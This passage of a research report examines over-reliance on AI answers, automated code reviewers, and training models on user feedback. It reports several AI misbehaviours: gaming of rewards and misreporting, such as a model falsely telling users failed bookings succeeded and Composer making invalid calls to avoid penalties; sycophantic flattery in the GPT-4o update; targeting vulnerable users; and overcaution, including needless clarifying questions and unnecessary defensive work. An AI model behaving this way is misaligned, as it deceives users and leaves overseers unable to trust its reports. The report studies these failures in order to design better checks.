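Explanations can also expose an error by contradicting themselves. Theta said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not vary this on purpose. If training makes a model's arguments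 more consistent without making its answers more accurate, as Wen and colleagues observed with texts, users will lose this clue.

Putting the evidence on the same screen makes people more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two documents beside each verdict. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

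They used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation made no significant difference. But people who saw no explanation read more, and 83% of them opened every document, compared with 55–57% in the other two groups. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

The experiments do not show that the documents caused the gap between 35.7% and the much higher figures from Kim and colleagues. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues could open the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. Participants could also choose more research without having to do any, which made it easy to reject a verdict. The documents did not name their publishers, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, so an aid that shows extracts should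 probably also show where they come from.

The effort needed to check an answer explains much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. The nurse can compare a dose with a line from a reference work in a few seconds, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Checking an argument about the liver requires knowledge of pharmacology. Jain and colleagues' raters likewise did better with quotations than with the AI's reasoning.

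### Stated uncertainty

A confidence score or a phrase such as "I'm not sure" can help users decide which answers to check only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. People respond to these signals even when they are uninformative. Warren and colleagues balanced the claims in their study so that the AI's stated certainty did not predict whether it was right, but participants still used 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of its low-certainty ones.

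The opposite signal is confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently phrased answers about 65% of the time. Multiplying how often people relied on such phrasing by how often each model used it for wrong answers gives an estimated risk of nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are old now, but the calculation shows that a developer can lower the risk by changing how a model phrases its answers, even if users stay just as trusting.

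Highlighting individual words is harder to get right. Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. A model may split its probability between two words with the same meaning, or give a high probability to a wrong dose, so the highlighting doesn't reliably show which statements are false. Participants did not know how the system chose the words. They followed less of the wrong advice but also, it seems, less of the right advice, and rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version.

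### Making users answer first

Some aids, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, slow people down on purpose. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop before they act on a first impression. The nurse might have to enter her own estimate of the dose before her software shows the model's. If her estimate is half the model's, she has a reason to check the dose again.

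The evidence is mixed. In an early experiment with an older kind of AI, forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing steps reduced the AI's influence on biased decisions. They did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

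In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, every group answered before seeing the advice, including the group given plain advice, so the experiment can't show what answering first achieves. Leaving out the final answer was an extra forcing step. In the bean-jar task, it meant participants had to finish the model's calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate at all towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants also spent much longer on the advice.

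Answering a question before seeing the model's answer is most useful to people who know enough to make a reasonable guess. A nurse who has never given a particular antibiotic, for example, would be comparing the model's dose with an uninformed guess.

### A critique from a second model

A second model could read the first model's answer and point out possible errors, as OpenAI's code reviewer does for programmers. This is appealing given the experiment by Kim and colleagues, because the second model can catch a contradiction that a hurried reader would miss. Unlike a general warning, it can also show nothing when it finds no errors.

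The experiments on critiques described earlier involved raters and AI judges, who have more time to read an argument than a doctor with a patient waiting. For end users, the critic's false alarms may matter more than its skill at finding errors. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model it checks is right 60% of the time, 1,000 answers produce 280 correct flags and 60 false alarms. If that model is right 90% of the time, they produce 70 correct flags and 90 false alarms. Most of the warnings are then mistaken, even though the critic is just as accurate on right and wrong answers as before, and users may reasonably start to ignore them.

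A critique therefore needs to point to something the nurse can check quickly, as the earlier example about the liver and the kidneys did. The second model may also share the first one's mistakes, especially if both come from the same developer, and the absence of a critique would then falsely reassure her.

### What an aid does over 1,000 answers

Many of these aids make people more cautious about both right and wrong answers. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is right.

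In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed 79.8% of wrong answers and 92.7% of right ones. Suppose an aid lowers these rates to 60% and 88%. An answer counts as misjudged if the user follows it when it is wrong or rejects it when it is right.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model right 60% of the time, no aid | Same model, with aid | Model right 90% of the time, no aid | Same model, with aid |
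|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 319 | 240 | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers rejected | 44 | 72 | 66 | 108 |
| Total misjudged | 363 | 312 | 146 | 168 |

The aid prevents 51 misjudgements with the weaker model and adds about 22 with the better one. A user who followed every answer would make 400 misjudgements with the weaker model. With the better model, that user would make 100, which is fewer than people make with or without the aid. The meta-analyses found the same pattern.

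In general, if an aid lowers the share of wrong answers that people follow by *w* points and the share of right answers by *r* points, it reduces the total number of misjudgements only when the model's accuracy is below

*w* / (*w* + *r*)

Here *w* is 19.8 and *r* is 4.7, so the limit is about 81%. For the highlighting on the logic questions it is only 56%, if the measured changes are taken at face value and the limit is applied to cases where the advice differed from the user's first answer. Kim and colleagues' sources have no limit because they improved both rates. Explanations alone raised both rates, which reverses the rule. By those figures, they reduce misjudgements whenever the model is right more than about 29% of the time, though a designer who looked only at over-reliance would have rejected them.

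But the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. If the nurse rejects a correct dose, she spends a few minutes looking it up, but if she follows a wrong one, she may kill someone. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the aid in the table is worthwhile if following a wrong answer is more than about 2.1 times as bad as rejecting a right one. With a model that is right 99% of the time, it has to be about 24 times as bad. A ratio that high is still plausible for antibiotics, but not for film recommendations.

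The calculation assumes that people follow advice at the same rates however good the model is, but they probably don't. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who rarely see wrong answers may be even more likely to follow one. Only a trial with the actual users can settle this.

### An acceptance test

The trial should randomly assign users to the system with the aid or the same system without it. Participants should resemble the people who will use the aid, because the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Nurses should therefore test a dosing aid on simulated patients with full charts, so they can use the kind of knowledge they have on the ward. Simulation also keeps the planted errors away from real patients.

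The errors should include persuasive ones like the story about the liver. The error rate is a compromise. If half the answers are wrong, as in most of the experiments above, participants have good reason to be suspicious, but if only 1% are wrong, the trial needs a huge number of answers to measure over-reliance.

The organisers should measure how often people follow wrong answers, how often they follow right ones, how accurate their final decisions are and how long they take. Confidence is also worth recording, since Bo and colleagues found that it rose more after people made the wrong choice about the logic advice than after the right one. They asked people for an answer before showing the advice, which makes reliance easier to measure but is itself a forcing step. A separate group working without the model can provide the baseline instead.

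Detecting that an aid makes users follow fewer right answers usually takes a larger trial than detecting that it makes them follow fewer wrong ones, so this harm is easy to miss. With the conventional statistical thresholds (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 80 wrong answers per group to detect a fall from 79.8% to 60% in the share that users follow. It needs about 615 right answers per group to detect a fall from 92.7% to 88%. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because several answers from the same person aren't independent. Researchers running a small trial could easily find that an aid reduces over-reliance, find "no significant effect" on under-reliance, and approve an aid that makes decisions worse.

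The organisers should also decide what counts as success before they see any results, and stop adjusting the aid before the final test. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, follow this order when they choose rules for sending an AI agent's cases to human reviewers. They select the rule that requires the least human review while meeting a target on one set of cases, freeze it and then test it on others. In their example, on questions about patients' records, two models had almost the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach a target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A hospital that switches to a new model should therefore repeat the trial, even if the new model is as accurate as the old one.

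The hospital should also repeat the trial after users have had several weeks of practice. By then they may have stopped reading the warning or learned which answers need checking. Jain and colleagues' raters no longer gained significantly from quotations once they had more experience. Berger and colleagues found only three papers that examined how people's use of AI changed from one question to the next when they received feedback. After each simulated case, the hospital could tell nurses whether the answer had contained a planted error, feedback they seldom get on the ward. These drills would then be part of the aid, so the trial should count the time they take.

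## Using one automatic checker for both jobs

The same bug-finding program could grade a model's attempts during training and review code that people are about to use, since both jobs involve looking for mistakes in code. But OpenAI has built bug-finders for raters and for programmers, and its researchers concluded that the checker used in training should not be the one that programmers see.

### CriticGPT, a critic for raters

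CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it to help raters notice bugs they would otherwise miss, so that RLHF would have better labels (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT quoted suspicious lines from an answer and commented on each. In one example, ChatGPT had tried to restrict users to a folder by checking that each file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name began the same way would also pass.

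OpenAI needed code with known bugs to train the critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs hard to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic on those rankings with RLHF.

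CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each answer. It also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, and asked people to look again wherever it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critiques lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged.

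CriticGPT also invented bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

Longer critiques reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect new labels and run RLHF again for each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that any consistent bias from the critic could counteract the improvement.

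### A reviewer for programmers

CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. OpenAI later built a code reviewer into its Codex models, and Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, is the lead author of OpenAI's account of that reviewer. It reads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's shared code. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, but this one can open the rest of the project and run the code. When Trębacz and her co-authors gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

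By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, in addition to the company's own. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code that people wrote.

These rates are hard to interpret, partly because a busy programmer may dismiss a correct comment. In a talk, Trębacz described spending an hour on a comment about her own code before she accepted that it was right. The rates also leave out every bug that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and her co-authors take the similar rates for Codex's code and people's code as a sign that the reviewer still works on both, but neither rate would change if Codex overlooked the same bug when writing and when reviewing.

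Outside researchers have found a similar rate. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. People marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for Copilot. But people can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. Using a stricter measure, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

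### Why the two checkers should differ

Trębacz and her co-authors give three reasons for not releasing the reward model as the reviewer. False alarms matter less in a training check because no programmer has to read them, so its designers can try to catch as many errors as possible. The check can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code is supposed to do. Finally, people don't have to trust it, because the training software applies its score automatically.

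An automatic reviewer that checks code for people usually has to infer what the programmer intended. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes a one-line change that renames an internal notification. The code still compiles, but other software that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification. Without information about that software, a reviewer has little basis for flagging the change. When OpenAI let teams write such facts into a file of rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations in a test designed around those rules, compared with 58.3% without them. Broad rules, however, easily produced unnecessary comments.

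Missing context is also a common reason for rejecting comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 112 of them, the programmer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong. If this happens often, people stop reading the comments.

### When a comment is worth showing

Trębacz and her co-authors express this trade-off as a formula. Suppose a comment has probability *P* of being correct. If a real bug costs *S* to miss, checking the comment costs *V* and a false alarm does a further *F* of damage, then the expected benefit of showing the comment is

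*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

Say that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10. The benefit is then 70*P* − 15 minutes, which is positive when *P* is above 15/70, or about 21%. In general, a comment is worth showing when

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

A comment about a typo might save only 4 minutes. The checking time here is longer than that, so the comment is never worth showing, even if it is certainly right.

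| Kind of comment | Saved if right | Time to check | Cost of a false alarm | Worth showing if *P* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 21% |
| Typo | 4 min | 5 min | 10 min | Never |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 min | 60 min | 10 min | Never |
| Serious bug that is hard to confirm | 600 min | 60 min | 10 min | 11% |
| Ordinary bug, when false alarms damage trust | 60 min | 5 min | 60 min | 54% |

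The minutes are invented, but they show why no single threshold suits every project. A reviewer should show doubtful warnings for a payment system but hide them for a personal research notebook. The harm from a false alarm is the hardest number to estimate, because it includes the real bugs that people miss once they have learned to ignore the reviewer. OpenAI's team accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, and it lets programmers adjust the balance with instructions.

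### What a false alarm does in training

During training, a false alarm wastes nobody's time, but the code-writing model learns to avoid whatever the checker flagged. If a checker flagged every file opened without error handling, the model would learn to add error handling everywhere, even where nothing could go wrong.

This is why the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic switched formats when the grader wrongly rejected one. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme test, in which the grader rejected correct answers in English and the models switched to Chinese. The arithmetic may still be right, but the answers are not much use to someone who reads only English.

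False alarms also reduce accuracy somewhat. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model scored 51.8 after training with an ordinary checker and 54.5 when researchers corrected the checker's false alarms. False acceptances do more damage. In an experiment with two graders that were equally unreliable as measured by *J*, the model scored 16.0 with the one whose errors were mostly false alarms and 14.6 with the one whose errors were mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. This supports OpenAI's view that a training check should err towards rejecting answers.

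Trębacz and her co-authors worry that a model trained to pass such a check may become overly cautious. Coding agents do have this fault. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks containing evidence that a particular precaution was unnecessary. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents did unnecessary defensive work in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. In a follow-up with 20 developers, the unnecessary work lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

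*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) reports that overly defensive runs succeed as often as others. A reward for success alone therefore does not train the model out of this behavior, whatever caused it. This is a simpler explanation than oversensitive training checks, which the study does not show to be the cause.

### Keeping one checker out of training

Optimising a model against a checker can make that checker less informative about the model afterwards, even if the model never learns to trick it.

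Suppose a model writes 1,000 code changes and 100 of them contain a bug. Checker A finds 80 of the bugs and misses 20. Training the model against A removes 75 of the 80 bugs that A can find and none of the 20 that it misses. A then finds only 5 of the 25 remaining bugs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a bug | 10% | 2.5% |
| Share of bugs that A finds | 80% | 20% |
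| Changes with a bug, among those A passes | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Training has made the code much better. But a clean review from A used to cut the risk of a bug from 10% to 2.2%, and now cuts it only from 2.5% to 2.0%. Now suppose that checker B finds just 60% of bugs, but its misses have nothing to do with A's. B still finds 15 of the remaining 25, and a clean review from B cuts the risk to 1.0%. Although B was the weaker checker before training, it is now the more useful one. (The example ignores false alarms. It also assumes that training doesn't add bugs that A misses, though rewarding false acceptances can do exactly that.)

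Developers should keep at least one good checker out of training and use it only to measure the result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs, using AI checkers that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. They then scored the model by running tests. Its best score was 0.871 with a large AI checker and 0.704 with a small one, compared with 0.900 when real tests provided the reward. They did only one training run with each AI checker, but they could not have measured the difference without the separate tests.

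The reserved checker also needs to make different mistakes from the training checker, and a model from another company may not be different enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Tests the model has never seen, or a few hours of an expert's time, are probably a better choice. A developer should retest the reserved checker as the model improves. In another study they cite, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, even though nobody had trained the models against it.

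A developer who keeps a checker out of training gives up the improvement its verdicts could have brought. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect grader at every tenth training step was enough to make a permanent plateau temporary. A developer with plenty of reliable tests can use most of them in training and reserve a random sample. The choice is harder when reliable checks are scarce, but a developer who uses all of them in training can no longer tell how well the training worked.

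### The case for sharing a model

A shared model is cheaper to build and run than two separate ones, and learning to criticise code may help a model write it. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained one model on a mixture of 80% coding tasks and 20% critique tasks. The smaller version scored 59.0 on a coding benchmark, 2.4 points more than the same model trained only on coding. Training only on critiques worked less well, because the model got used to judging solutions instead of writing them.

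In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a coder and a critic together on the same attempts. The coder did better on eight benchmarks than one trained without a critic, and it needed fewer training steps.

These results are good evidence for training the two skills together, but neither method relies on the model's judgement alone. Ruan and colleagues rewarded a critique when its verdict matched test results, and Cao and He used the critic's signal only when it agreed with the result of running the code. Both studies also emphasise gains in writing code, which don't show how well the critic finds the bugs that remain in that code.

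OpenAI compromises by treating review as a separate task from the training reward but using the same underlying Codex model to write and review code. Trębacz and her co-authors expect both skills to improve together as the model does. They also watch for signs that the model has learned to avoid its own checks, but admit that they have no clean way to measure this directly.

Many organisations use a similar arrangement. In a survey sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that, among AI-written pull requests that AI also reviewed, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own, Codex 54.1% and Claude Code 0.5%. A different product might use a different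 underlying model, but it doesn't have to.

A shared model backed by real tests is probably a reasonable choice for most teams. The argument for separate models is strongest where tests cover little of what could go wrong, as with security holes, because the reviewer's blind spots matter most there.

### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

Trębacz and her co-authors call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. In her talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see this. The company has also seen fewer cases where merged code needed a bug fix, so the reviewer seems to have helped overall so far.

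The formula for showing comments makes this kind of over-reliance more dangerous, because a reviewer that follows it hides every suspicion below the threshold. If the threshold is 21% and the reviewer has ten independent suspicions about a change, each with a 15% chance of being right, it shows none of them. Yet the chance that at least one is right is about 80%. The programmer sees the same clean review as for a change that raised no suspicions.

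An interface could reduce this problem by showing how many doubtful findings it has hidden and letting the programmer open them before an important release. People also need to keep the final decision. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, Anthropic's reviewer filters out likely false alarms but cannot approve a pull request. Srikanth likewise describes OpenAI's tool as "an additional reviewer", with tests and required approvals still in force. A required approval helps only if the person giving it reads the code, which gets harder as there is more of it. OpenAI's weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026.

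## When users' reactions become training data

The nurse's judgement that the dose is too high keeps her from giving it. If she also presses the thumbs-down button below the answer, the developer may use the same judgement to change the model.

Whether a user's rating becomes training data depends on the company and the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. It does not train on business customers' conversations by default.

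Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes similar rules for personal accounts. Anthropic trains on ordinary conversations if the user allows it. When someone presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's account and may use the conversation for training. Rating an answer in one of Anthropic's commercial products can also make that conversation available for training. A nurse who rates an answer may therefore send Anthropic the patient details in the conversation.

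These policies set out what the companies may do, which is broader than what happens to any particular click.

### From a click to a reward

Ratings are only one kind of reaction that a developer can use.

| Reaction | How a developer can turn it into reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A heart or a thumbs-up | A reward model learns to predict which answers get one | Errors that the user believed |
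| Another message within ten minutes | A reward model learns to predict whether the user will continue | Whether she continued because the answer was good or because it was useless |
| Keeping or undoing an edit | Kept edits count in the model's favour | Bugs that nobody has found yet |
| A complaint in the next message | Complaints count against the model | Users who gave up without complaining |

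None of these reactions can reflect an error the user did not notice. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0. Suppose also that users who believe an answer press thumbs-up 5% of the time, and users who spot an error press thumbs-down 20% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Users who spot an error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0.050 |
| Clumsily wrong | 80% | −0.150 |
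| Persuasively wrong | 5% | 0.038 |

In this invented example, training on user feedback would quickly remove clumsy errors, but its main weakness is that persuasive errors score almost as high as correct answers. If a confident explanation raises the thumbs-up rate among users who believe it from 5% to 7%, persuasive errors score 0.057, which is higher than correct answers. Training then makes these errors more common, as it does when raters make a consistent mistake.

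*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one kind of user reaction was used to train a model. Users of Meta's chatbot could add a heart to a message, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers took a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had found it useful.

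They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
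| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The farewells increased because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

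Even the 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from roughly 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. More importantly for the nurse, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with other user reactions to Meta's character chatbots. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a reward model trained on thumbs scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. But "Is he on dialysis?" might be the most useful reply the nurse could get. The reward models were also influenced by the user's mood earlier in the conversation, and could perform well by using the topic rather than the quality of the answer.

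### The case for user data

Despite these problems, user data has advantages that paid raters cannot easily match. Users bring real tasks and know things that no rater does. If the nurse replies that the patient's dialysis has stopped, she exposes an error that a rater would have missed.

Han and colleagues also point out that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. Across ten versions of the chatbot, their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users left hearts. A low score is therefore a useful warning that users will like a new version less, but not that the version is less accurate.

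User reactions can also provide feedback on a large scale. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day with its Tab model, which suggests edits as people type. Every suggestion a programmer accepts or rejects can serve as feedback, and Cursor doesn't have to pay a rater for it.

A developer can get some of these benefits without using the reactions as rewards. Nie and colleagues took questions from real conversations but relied mainly on trained annotators to judge the answers. In one A/B test, active users used the chatbot 10.6% more when it was trained on conversations with the latest model rather than earlier models. The method would suit a medical assistant, although engagement is a doubtful goal for one. For example, the nurse's question could be used in training, with a pharmacist judging the answers.

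### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

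OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The thumbs data was one of several possible causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

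A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × (primary signal) + *w* × (thumbs signal)

The thumbs signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 higher than a candid one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.2 higher, but another change to training could cut that lead to 0.1. The table shows the candid answer's total lead.

| Candid answer's lead on the primary signal | *w* = 10% | *w* = 20% |
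|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, so a developer who tested the changes separately would approve both, even though together they make flattery score higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and the real interaction may have been more complicated.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI decided that the users' positive signals outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

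The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was partly testing the model with the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and the test. The expert testers were closer to the kind of checker a developer should keep out of training, but OpenAI overruled them.

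By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew there was a problem. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but they do not include a promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

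### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor goes much further in training on users' reactions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and calculates new weights. If the new version shows no significant decline on a set of tests, Cursor releases it. One cycle takes about five hours.

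The speed means that nearly all the feedback concerns the version that Cursor is about to update. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would make the model more likely to overdo whatever had earned a reward. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, but these measures are harder to improve with flattery than thumbs-up ratings are.

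The rewards also produced two unwanted behaviours. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so a failed task with an invalid call never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other behaviour Composer learned, which looked more polite, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it earned no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, Composer would have done much less editing. Cursor's reward had encouraged needless questions, whereas Meta's users discouraged useful ones.

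Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score. People with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat helps developers find a flaw to fix.

That is a good argument about faults that users can see. If a program crashes the first time a programmer runs it, Cursor is likely to find out quickly, since Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But code with a security hole may run perfectly and stay in the project for months, and a system that rewards code for staying would reward it. Jackson and colleagues themselves say the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

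Their own examples only partly support the argument. Both behaviours arose while real users were supplying the feedback, because of a gap in how Cursor processed it. They say they discovered the needless questions through monitoring, not complaints. Even if users were annoyed, someone had to notice that the rate of edits was falling and work out why.

Longer tasks will make the feedback rarer, though Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because users will judge a finished piece of work. Feedback on the whole work may not reveal a single mistake, however. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct one faulty step among hundreds of tool calls by inserting a hint at that step and training the model towards the answer it gives with the hint. This is only a partial solution because something must first identify the faulty step.

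### When users can't see the failure

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the fault is invisible. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one task, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

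A real customer would discover the missing ticket eventually, but perhaps only at the airport, long after rating the conversation. Cursor's argument fails here because the bug report arrives too late to affect the reward.

Williams and colleagues then asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings but made it more likely to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at recognising. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

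The most troubling result came from simulated therapy-like conversations. Most users gave sensible feedback, but a few rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Mistreating a small share of users would barely change a model's average score. If a model mistreats 2% of its users and treats the others well, a random sample of 200 conversations contains about four bad ones, and a standard test without the relevant cues may contain none. In the experiment with 2%, scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

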